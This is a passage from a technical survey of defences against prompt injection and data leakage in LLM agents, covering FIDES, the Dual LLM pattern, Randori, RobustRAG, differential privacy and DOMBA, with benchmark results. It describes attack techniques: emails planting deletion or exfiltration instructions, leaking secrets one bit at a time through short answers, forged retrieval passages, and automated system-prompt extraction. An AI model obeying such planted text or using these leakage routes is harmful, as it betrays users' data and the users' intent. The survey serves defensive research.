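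GitHub's MCP server can now label its results in the way assumed in the table above. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, has an optional setting that keeps a context label and applies rules to selected tools from that server. According to Microsoft, the setting doesn't yet cover all tools and doesn't support other MCP servers. These gaps matter because a reference monitor has to check every attempt to use data. If a tool outside the system returned a stranger's text without a label, the context would still count as trusted, and later checks would rely on a false label.

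For other servers, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels from outside. A developer must describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a rule for each tool. Microsoft also suggests inferring cautious labels from what a tool does. For example, the program can treat results as private if the tool requires a login and as untrusted if it reaches the open web.

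Microsoft added labels to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, as it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Its documentation still describes the feature as experimental. A developer can set the feature to block calls that break a rule or to refer them to a person.

The example policy for Teams looks up a channel's members when the agent tries to post, so it doesn't rely on the model to identify them, but it doesn't cover people who join later. Microsoft also suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, which would extend the reader rule to image addresses like those used in the ReLeak attacks.

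FLOWSH, also from Microsoft's researchers, has had the most demanding test. Kim and colleagues gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the attacker's text reached the model, much like the imaginary adversary used to define a hard guarantee. None of the 40 attack runs succeeded, compared with all 51 when the agent had no restrictions. Because the attacker controlled the output, the result doesn't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists manipulation. The test covered only the 19 attack scenarios the researchers chose, so it can't rule out a bug that none of those scenarios would trigger.

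### FlowSeal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) proposes FlowSeal, a defence against people who ask an agent for information they shouldn't have. FlowSeal labels data using records of ownership, such as the sender of an email or the access list of a document. Code intercepts every tool call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code allows trusted recipients and blocks blacklisted ones. For all other recipients, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

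In one of the paper's examples, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. She shares a page of true and false entries about Mark and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent never writes anything confidential, but the entries it leaves tell her the truth. The paper compares FlowSeal with detailed instructions that require the agent to verify identities and obtain consent. The share of sensitive items leaked was:

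| Attack | Instructions | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Ask it to delete false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Make the request by email and have the answer written on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

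The paper proves that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. For any recipient who is on neither list, the labels ensure that a check takes place, but a model decides the result, so FlowSeal's protection is best-effort.

The researchers also replaced the checking model with fixed answers. When the code always approved, leaks in the shared-page attack rose to 24.9%. When it always blocked, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. The measured leak rate in that version was still 1.3%, although the theorem rules out leaks. Either the model that scored the leaks made mistakes or some information got past the interceptor.

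FlowSeal also reduced legitimate sharing. When owners were willing to consent, the agent delivered the requested information in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0–85.6% with the other defences tested, partly because it asked for consent less often.

The paper leaves prompt injection out of scope, on the grounds that recent models resist it better. But the checking model reads the message it judges, so an attacker who controlled the agent could add text to the message to persuade the checker to allow it. The paper also warns that someone could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless. A strict reader rule would block all of those messages regardless of content, along with every harmless message to the same person.

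## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Under the trust rule, a single newsletter from a stranger can stop Alex's assistant from taking any consequential action for the rest of the run. The rule applies to the context of the model that requests the action, so a designer can avoid the problem by keeping the newsletter out of that context. A second model, which can't request actions, reads the newsletter instead.

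### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with three parts. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can request tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools and returns only a value. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, passes data between the models and displays the results. If Alex asks for a summary of his latest email, the three parts work as follows:

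1. The controller passes Alex's request to the planner.
2. The planner requests the latest email, to be stored under the name VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner requests a call to the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarize this: VAR1".
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. The planner learns only that the summary is ready.
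6. The planner outputs "Your latest email, summarized: VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on Alex's screen.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete all of Alex's mail. The quarantined model may well try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner, which has the tool, never receives the instruction. The two-line proof for Priya's email applies here too, with the attacker's text in place of the secret. Nothing derived from that text reaches the planner, so for any pair of models, the planner's tool calls have the same distribution whatever the email contains.

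The proof fails if any other information about the email gets through, such as in an error message that quotes the subject line. Willison himself called the design "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and one such mistake would waste all the effort. The design also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, which is false if Alex pastes in text that a stranger sent him.

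### Forwarding, summarising and scheduling

Costa and colleagues built on Willison's pattern in FIDES, their label-tracking agent. FIDES hides part of a tool result only if showing it to the planner would make the label of the planner's context more restrictive. It checks each field separately, so the planner might receive an email's arrival time but only placeholders for its subject and body. The hidden values keep their labels, and the reader rule still applies when the program sends them anywhere.

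Costa and colleagues judge each of three example tasks by whether the model generated its tool calls from trusted inputs alone. This criterion is weaker than the trust rule in the previous section because it allows a trusted call to contain untrusted arguments.

In the first task, the user wants the top three emails in his mailbox sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. An ordinary agent would read the emails and then write the message, so its request to send would come from a context that contains three possibly hostile texts. The FIDES planner makes two calls:

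1. read_emails(number=3), whose result the program stores as "emails"
2. send_message(to=colleague, message=emails)

The planner chooses the tool and the recipient using only the user's request. Code then replaces the placeholder "emails" with the actual text just before the second call runs.

The second task is to send the colleague a summary of the three emails. The planner adds a call between the other two. In this call, the quarantined model summarises "emails" and the program stores the output as "summary". The last call then sends "summary", which the planner has not read.

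In the third task, the agent has to check the three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. Passing references around doesn't help the planner decide whether to create the event. FIDES handles this in five steps:

1. The planner requests the emails, and the program hides them.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and requires the answer to be "true" or "false".
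3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is "true", the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another hidden value.
5. The planner creates the event from that hidden value.

Step 3 breaks the rule about trusted inputs, because the answer comes from a model that has read untrusted emails.

### When the steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it whatever the data turned out to be. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the agent's data is d, the condition is

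⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, with the intersection taken over every possible d.

Forwarding and summarising meet this condition, as long as a reference such as "emails" counts as the same argument whatever it contains. The meeting task is data-dependent because only some mailboxes require an event, so no single sequence is right for all of them.

The earlier definition of integrity requires a decision to have the same distribution whatever the attacker writes. No system can satisfy it for the meeting task, because the user has asked for a decision that depends on what other people wrote. The designer therefore has to make an exception through endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted.

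FIDES can base this exception on the data's type. The answer's label marks it as untrusted and limited to "true" or "false", and a policy may accept such values where it would reject free text. The program enforces the type with constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break the required format. An adversary in the quarantined model's place could still lie but could not add an instruction to the answer.

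This leaves a weaker guarantee that still holds for every model. Let q(a) be the probability that the quarantined model answers "true" when the attacker's text is a. Then

Decision(M, a) = q(a) · D₁ + (1 − q(a)) · D₀

where D₁ and D₀ are the distributions of the planner's decisions after "true" and after "false". Neither depends on a, so the attacker can influence only how likely each answer is. He can make the agent create a calendar event, but he can't make it forward Alex's mail unless the planner might have done that anyway after one of the two answers.

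A policy can also allow a choice from a short list of actions. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the options are scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. An attacker who writes the email can then cause it to be forwarded. Keeping the list short limits the attacker's options, but the designer still has to make sure that each action is acceptable even if an attacker chooses it.

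*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* bases its defence on this restriction. Its quarantined agent may return several values at once, but each must be one of a few permitted types, such as true or false, and never free text.

Short answers can also limit declassification. Suppose only Priya's email says that the sales meeting has moved, and Marco asks whether it has. Alex could allow the assistant to release a yes or no derived from her email, but not the email itself. The answer might still be misleading or reveal something else about the email, but it can reveal at most one bit of information.

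### Counting the bits

An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight at most 3. These limits add up over several answers. Twenty choices among eight can carry 60 bits, which is more than the log₂ 10¹⁶ ≈ 53 bits in a 16-digit number such as the one on a payment card. An agent that releases 20 harmless-looking category labels, each chosen from eight, could therefore be releasing a complete card number.

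A single short answer can reveal only a little. With any model, an answer chosen from eight options raises a stranger's chance of guessing the bank customer's PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000, because each answer can lead him to only one guess. But five such answers carry up to 15 bits, which is enough to reveal the whole PIN.

The count has to include every outcome an observer can distinguish. If the quarantined model can also visibly fail to answer, a choice among eight outcomes becomes a choice among nine, and the limit for 20 answers rises from 60 bits to about 63.

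FIDES's type labels limit the size of each answer but not the number of answers. The program combines two true-or-false labels into another true-or-false label, so a context with 1,000 such answers gets the same label as a context with one. An adversary in the planner's place could reconstruct an email by asking about it one bit at a time. At five bits per character, 1,000 answers would be enough for a 200-character instruction. A hard limit on total influence therefore also requires a cap on the number of answers.

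Changing even one bit can do serious damage. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. A hotel that can plant a false review needs only to change the answer from "no" to "yes" to get the booking. Similarly, Marco may want to know only whether sales went up, and changing that one bit would give him the wrong answer.

The limit quickly becomes meaningless as values get longer. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent read function names from untrusted documentation if they are no longer than 30 characters. A 30-character name of lower-case letters and underscores can hold about 143 bits. He suggests an attacker might get through with a name like "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which refers to a command for deleting files.

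### Distorted summaries and chosen details

With Willison's pattern, an attacker can't choose which action the agent takes but can still affect the text it handles. In the summary task, the attacker could use one of the emails to instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and the planner would still send it to the right colleague. All three emails go into the same model call, so a hostile email can also change the summary of the other two.

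Willison's 2025 post gives a similar example, in which an agent plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can still corrupt the schedule, so how much this protection helps depends on what the boss does with a false schedule.

An attacker may also try to get the user to send him private data. Willison imagines an email that makes the quarantined model encode the data as a string of characters and tell the user to paste it into a website to get a fun picture of a monkey. The planner never requests a forbidden action, because the user sends the data.

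In the meeting task, whoever requests the meeting also supplies its details. If the calendar automatically invites the participants, an attacker can choose who receives an invitation and what it contains. FIDES can require some arguments to be trusted, and Costa and colleagues suggest requiring this for a message's recipient but not its text. If a developer applied the same rule to the meeting's participants, the agent could no longer take them from the email as the user wanted.

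Text hidden from the planner can also influence it. In another AgentDojo task, the user wants to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner sees only placeholders for the senders and contents, but it can count the messages, and it picks a channel that has none. Anyone who can post in that channel can change the planner's choice by doing so.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They paired each task with every attack goal from the same simulated setting. The injections were written by someone who knew the agent's tools and could tell the model which ones to call. The numbers of successful injections, averaged over five runs, were:

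| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Planner that can never see hidden values | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES let some attacks through because its planner can request a hidden value, and nothing then stopped it from following instructions in that value. In the same test, 20 attacks succeeded against a best-effort defence in which the model chose its tools before reading any data. Separating the models therefore protected FIDES about as well as a good best-effort measure while the planner could choose when to view hidden values.

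The policy checks reduced the number of successful attacks to zero even for the ordinary agent, but this count includes only attacks that broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only text. One excluded attack made the agent recommend a travel destination as "incredibly gorgeous". The researchers also marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, so the test could not show what happens when a label is missing.

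The advantage of hiding data is that the agent can complete more tasks under the policy. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

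Averaged over the four settings, the policy checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50% of tasks under the same checks. The checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's rate in the travel setting, because the policy allowed many of the travel tools to run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent there because GPT-4o often failed to use the hidden values correctly. When FIDES used o1, an early reasoning model, it averaged 61% with the checks, and its travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

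Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a better planner can't remove a task's dependence on data. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to block. The experiment did not include constrained answers, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks a yes-or-no exception would let the agent complete, or how many attacks the exception would let in.

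One task succeeded for a bad reason. The user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden. It decided that a large payment was suspicious without looking at the description. Its context therefore stayed trusted, and the policy allowed it to change the password.

Microsoft included FIDES in the experimental security feature of its Agent Framework. By default, the feature hides untrusted tool results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model when the agent needs to process them. This requires a second model call, and the main model has to work from summaries. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the feature treats its results as trusted and public, so they go straight to the main model.

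### Endorsement as a command

Garby and colleagues object that FIDES's type-based exception is hard to audit. When a policy accepts a yes or no, a reviewer can't tell from the record of the run whether the developer intended to allow that particular value. In their LLMbda language, a program can endorse a value only with an explicit command, which a reviewer can find in the code.

In their example, an agent has to label its reply to an email with a category. The quarantined model reads the email and picks the category, and the program endorses the result so that it can go in the reply's subject line. As long as code checks the result against a fixed list, an attacker can change which category appears but can't write his own subject line.

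The program must endorse a copy of the untrusted value before testing whether that copy is on the list. If it tests the value first, the result is untrusted too. Everything the program does because of that result inherits the untrusted label, including the endorsement, which then has no effect. The program uses the endorsed copy only if it is on the list. Otherwise it returns the original value, which is still untrusted. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the bit limit for this method to future work.

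Inherited labels also limit which code can endorse data. Code that a model writes after reading untrusted text runs with an untrusted label, so its endorsements have no effect. An attacker could get around this if the program endorsed the attacker's text before the model read it. To prevent such chains of endorsements, Garby and colleagues propose marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again.

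### The Randori agent

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori. Its planner writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted data arrives. That program can call tools, query a quarantined model and endorse values.

Models often make mistakes in code and need to see the error messages to fix them. But an error message from a run on real data may contain an attacker's text, and a planner that reads it is no longer separate from the data. Randori therefore runs the program on mock data first, where reading a file always returns the same placeholder text and sending money does nothing. The planner uses the errors from these runs to revise its program, and only the final version runs on the real account.

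The earlier agent CaMeL, whose planner also writes code, censors the error messages instead. By Garby and colleagues' account, this gives no formal guarantee.

The researchers tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There were 16 tasks and 9 attacks, which made 144 combinations, and they ran each combination three times with three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran CaMeL with two of the models. The table counts only the CaMeL runs that finished:

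| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

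Randori completed about as many tasks with its checks on as CaMeL did with its policy off, and roughly twice as many as CaMeL with its policy on. The comparison somewhat favors Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. For example, its rule for scheduling a payment requires the amount to be trusted but not the recipient. Randori's planner also received fourteen rules about pitfalls the researchers had found during development. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more.

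The 1,296 security runs are weaker evidence about endorsement and labels than their number suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a sensible program for the user's task. For example, an attacker can't steal money through a program that only summarises recent transactions. Writing the program in advance is normally enough to stop these attacks, and CaMeL resisted more than 98% of all attacks even with its policy off. The other 47 combinations are a better test of Randori's checks, and Randori failed in 2 of their 423 runs.

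Both failures came from the swapped bill described earlier. The planner had written a program that endorsed the payment details, so the money went to the attacker. A short list of permitted values would not work because the agent has to accept an account number it has never seen. Garby and colleagues regard the user's request as authorising trust in those details.

Randori's protection against manipulation is only best-effort because the planner decides what to endorse. An adversary acting as the planner could write a program that endorses everything it reads, although these endorsements could not expose secrets.

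The researchers also tested Randori without endorsement on Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. It resisted all 864 attacks, but the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsement, Randori can pay neither the attacker's bill nor a genuine bill from a file.

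## Splitting data among separate model calls

In Willison's design, one hostile email could distort the summary of two honest ones, because the quarantined model read all three in the same call. If the program makes a separate call for each email, the hostile text can affect only one of the three results. The attacker still has some influence when the program combines the results, but code can limit how much. Similar methods can limit how much an answer reveals about any one private record.

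### One vote per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to document search. Its system, RobustRAG, retrieves ten passages, has the model answer the question from each one separately, and combines the ten answers. For a multiple-choice question, code counts the answers as votes.

Suppose seven passages support answer A and three support B. If an attacker replaces one of the seven with a forgery that supports B, the vote becomes 6 to 4 and A still wins. Two forgeries can force a tie. In general, j forged passages can cut the winner's lead by at most 2j votes, so they can't change the result if the lead is larger than 2j.

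An attacker who can only add passages may have less power, because new passages push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. If the bottom two already supported B, adding two forged passages supporting B would leave the vote at 7 to 3.

The forged passage enters only one of the ten calls, so it can change at most one vote, whichever model is used. But how far the winning answer leads depends on the model. If an adversary replaced the model, it could split the votes from the honest passages evenly, and a single forgery would then decide the answer. An answer with a wide lead can still be false, because seven honest passages can repeat the same mistake.

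The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of forged passages. Xiang and colleagues consider a low limit realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. It is less realistic for a mailbox. If Marco sends Alex six emails and the search returns them all, his emails make up a majority of the results.

### Combining written answers

Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. In RobustRAG, code therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages in its prompt.

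For short answers, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so a single forged passage can't introduce a new word, but it can supply the second appearance of a word found in one other answer. Whichever model writes the final answer, the forged text can affect it only by changing which of these borderline words are kept.

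To certify a question, the researchers ran the model on every combination of borderline words and checked that even the worst answer was correct. With one forged passage among ten, they certified 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. These percentages apply only to the models and questions tested, so a company that changes its model has to certify again.

In one test of written answers, RobustRAG got 71% right without an attack and 72% under a real prompt injection, but its certified figure was 38%. The certified figure includes a question only if no possible forgery would work.

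The protection largely disappears if few passages contain an answer. Passages that lead to "I don't know" don't count, and if five or fewer answers remain, a keyword needs to appear in only one of them. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a single injected document still succeeded in 20–43% of cases against a defence of this type, and such low thresholds may be why.

### What separate answers lose

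Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, compared RobustRAG with ordinary document search and with their own method. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, first without an attack and then with an injection in the lowest-ranked of ten passages:

| Method | News questions | General questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 77 → 64 | 66.6 → 41 | 81 → 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 → 70 | 60.4 → 59.4 | 61.2 → 61.4 |
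| ReliabilityRAG | 76 → 76 | 66 → 65.4 | 80.1 → 79 |

The first two columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the third shows a quality score out of 100. RobustRAG's scores barely change under attack, but using it lowers scores by about six points on short questions and 20 on biographies. The drop is larger for biographies because they are hard to write from a list of common keywords.

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model looks for contradictions between the answers, and code keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the group together. Shen and colleagues prove that a forged document is unlikely to be kept, but the proof assumes limits on how often the second model errs, so the protection is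 best-effort by the definition used here. If a forged document is kept, it shares a context with all the others.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid making many model calls. It bounds how far forged passages can shift a numerical representation of the combined passages' meaning. The bound does not cover the answer, which could change after a small shift.

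Any method that separates passages has trouble with questions that require combining them. If one email says that Priya wrote the sales report and another says who manages Priya, a call that includes only one of the emails doesn't have enough information to identify the manager of the report's author. *InceptionRAG* (2026) found that voting document by document reduced attacks but markedly lowered accuracy on such questions. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking these questions into simpler ones and voting on each, but leave this to future work.

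### Differential privacy

For confidentiality, the aim is to limit what an output reveals about any one record. Differential privacy requires that adding, removing or changing one record must not change the probability of any output by much. Let A be the whole program, including its model, and let D and D′ be two collections that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

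Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the ratio is larger. If both are zero, a single record has no influence, which is noninterference. The earlier coin-flipping program, with its factor of three, has ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

Small increases in ε greatly weaken the guarantee. If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Alex's record is in the collection, one output can raise this (ignoring δ) to at most 73% when ε is 1, 95% when it is 3, and 99.97% when it is 8.

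### Voting with noise

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, used voting to achieve differential privacy. In-context learning means putting solved examples in the prompt so that the model can imitate them. If a hospital uses patient records as examples, the model may repeat them. The method has four steps:

1. Code divides the examples into groups, with each example in only one group.
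2. The model answers the question once for each group.
3. Code counts the votes for each permitted answer.
4. Code adds random noise to each count and outputs the answer with the highest total.

Even if the model outputs a patient's record, the code counts that output only as a vote. One record can change only one vote, and the noise hides most of the effect. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, B wins about 8% of the time when the vote is 7 to 3 for A, and about 24% of the time when it is 6 to 4. Changing one record can therefore make B about three times as likely to win.

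The ratio is larger for lopsided votes. It is about 12 between a 10-to-0 vote and a 9-to-1 vote, but B wins less than 0.3% of the time in either case. The allowance δ covers rare outcomes like these.

The noise also causes mistakes, such as the 8% of runs in which B wins despite losing the vote 7 to 3. Using more groups makes these mistakes rarer, because the noise would almost never reverse a vote of 70 to 30.

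Wu, Panda and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3 models with a privacy budget, or total ε, meant to cover 10,000 questions. When sorting news articles into four topics, the model got 82.2% right with voting but no noise, 81.0% with ε = 3, 75.5% with ε = 1, and 52.6% without examples. Privacy removed a larger share of the benefit of examples when the model summarized conversations. On a measure of word overlap with a human summary, an ordinary prompt with examples scored 43.3, the best private method with ε = 1 scored 40.0, and a prompt without examples scored 35.3.

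The budget could cover so many questions because each question used only a small random sample of the examples, so any one record was rarely involved. A search engine can't sample at random because it has to return the documents that match the question.

### Repeated questions and repeated secrets

Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a system with ε = 10 per answer guarantees only ε = 1,000 after 100 answers. More careful accounting hardly improves this bound when ε per answer is so high.

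*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own budget instead. A question uses up some of a document's budget only if the document is relevant enough to it, and the program stops using the document when its budget runs out. The system answered hundreds of questions with a total ε of about 10. According to Zhang, each document's budget covered only one question in the reported setting. This may be acceptable if everyone asks about different things, but if the whole company asks about parental leave, the relevant pages will soon be unavailable.

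Another solution is to use the privacy budget once, to create an artificial collection of documents that resembles the real one. The program can then answer any number of questions from the artificial documents without further loss of privacy, but it can't recover details that they left out.

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a secret may appear in many of them. If a patient has 20 records and ε is 10 for each, the general bound for the patient is 200, which is no practical protection. Voting has the same problem. If seven of ten groups contain a document stating that sales rose 12%, "12%" wins the vote, because the method is designed to output information that many records share. Priya's figures would be safe only while few documents mentioned them.

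The guarantee also fails if the assistant shows its sources. Only documents in the collection can appear as sources, so displaying a document proves that it is in the collection. Zhang shows that a private system can display any identifiable document with probability at most δ, no matter how large ε is.

### Training with a privacy budget

*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that voting weakens the privacy guarantee with every answer, whereas training weakens it only once. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates how a batch of examples should change the model's weights. Differentially private training calculates the change for each example separately, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, and adds noise to the total before updating the weights.

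The result is a bound on how much any one example can affect the finished model. The bound holds for every later prompt, because the model's answers depend on the training data only through the weights. It holds even against an attacker who downloads and studies the weights. It doesn't cover private text that someone later puts in the context.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including a particular sequence can therefore raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e² ≈ 7.4 times what it would otherwise be, plus δ.

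However, the guarantee applies to each sequence, not to each document or person. The training program could split a long document across several sequences, and it could sample the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the general bound rises to ε = 14, or a factor of about 1.2 million. The bound gives no meaningful protection to a phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages.

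In practice, VaultGemma did better than these bounds require. The researchers took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, although they detected some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. It scored 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's older training recipe. Sinha and colleagues compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors when it writes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured its average factual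 accuracy on AI topics at 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

### DOMBA

A company that fine-tunes a model on internal documents has a harder problem, because a department's secrets may appear in thousands of them. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, only people who are allowed to read all the documents could use the model. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes a weaker limit that lets more people benefit from the same training data.

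One method divides a company's access levels, such as departments, into two halves and trains a model on each. For every token of an answer, code combines the two models' probabilities in a way that stays close to the lower one. If only the first model has learned that sales rose 12%, the second gives "12%" a low probability, and so does the combination. Both models learn the usual style of the company's emails, so the combination can still imitate it. For users in a particular department, the company also fine-tunes the model that wasn't trained on that department's half on the department's documents, so that both models have been trained on what those users may read.

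DOMBA works with relative probabilities. A token's relative probability is its probability divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. If r₁ and r₂ are a token's relative probabilities in the two models and r is its relative probability in the combination, then in any context

r ≤ γ · min(r₁, r₂)

When code combines the models by taking the minimum, γ is at most the square root of the typical factor by which their relative probabilities differ, where "typical" again means the geometric mean over the vocabulary. If they typically differ by a factor of 4, γ is at most 2. A sales figure with a relative probability of 500 in one model and 3 in the other then has a relative probability of at most 6 in the combination.

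The inequality holds for any two models, but γ varies with the context and has no fixed upper limit. An adversary in place of one model could make γ very large by disagreeing with the other about most tokens. The bound also applies to one token at a time, so a factor of 2 per token could compound to 1,024 over a ten-token secret. Unlike differential privacy, the bound doesn't limit how much the output reveals about a record.

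Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on recipes and film reviews, using a small language model from 2018. No token's relative probability in the combined output was more than 4.69 times the lower of the two models' values. With an ordinary average, the ratio reached 13 billion. They measured usefulness by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On recipes that the user was allowed to read, DOMBA scored 16.9, compared with 15.6 for one model trained on everything and 27.9 for separate models for each access level. DOMBA has to run two models for every answer.

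Some information still leaked. In one test, an attacker tried to tell secret words from similar words that were not secret. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect success, the attacker scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on film reviews, down from 0.81 and 0.83 with the single model.

DOMBA can also protect a secret only if it appears in only one half of the data. Departments that share secrets therefore have to go in the same half, which may be impossible if finance shares secrets with legal, legal with HR, and so on through the whole company. If both halves contain the sales figures, both models can learn them, and the lower of the two probabilities may still be high.

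## Filtering text and restricting actions after the model has answered

DOMBA and the voting methods shape an answer while the models are producing it. A program can also act on the finished output. For example, if Alex's assistant drafts a reply to Marco with Priya's figures in its context, code can inspect the draft before sending it. Controls at this stage can give as hard a guarantee as withholding the data, but only when they restrict what an output can do. A filter on the text gives a hard guarantee only about the wording.

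### Blocking the exact string

Suppose a program blocks every reply that contains the bank customer's PIN, 4071. Like the codename filter described earlier, it stops only the exact string. Moon and colleagues argue that filtering a finished reply isn't a true hard constraint because the secret can be paraphrased or split.

When the program withholds a reply, anyone who notices also learns that the reply contained the PIN. They can therefore learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the PIN from whether each reply is blocked, and 14 well-chosen questions can identify one number among 10,000.

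### Two tests of output filters

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how well such filters work. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets, such as an authentication token, in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round, scored the replies, and rewrote the most successful prompts for the next round. Security rules in the system prompt lasted 49 rounds before a nearly complete leak, and similar rules at both the beginning and end of the system prompt lasted 277. With a filter that blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, the researchers counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

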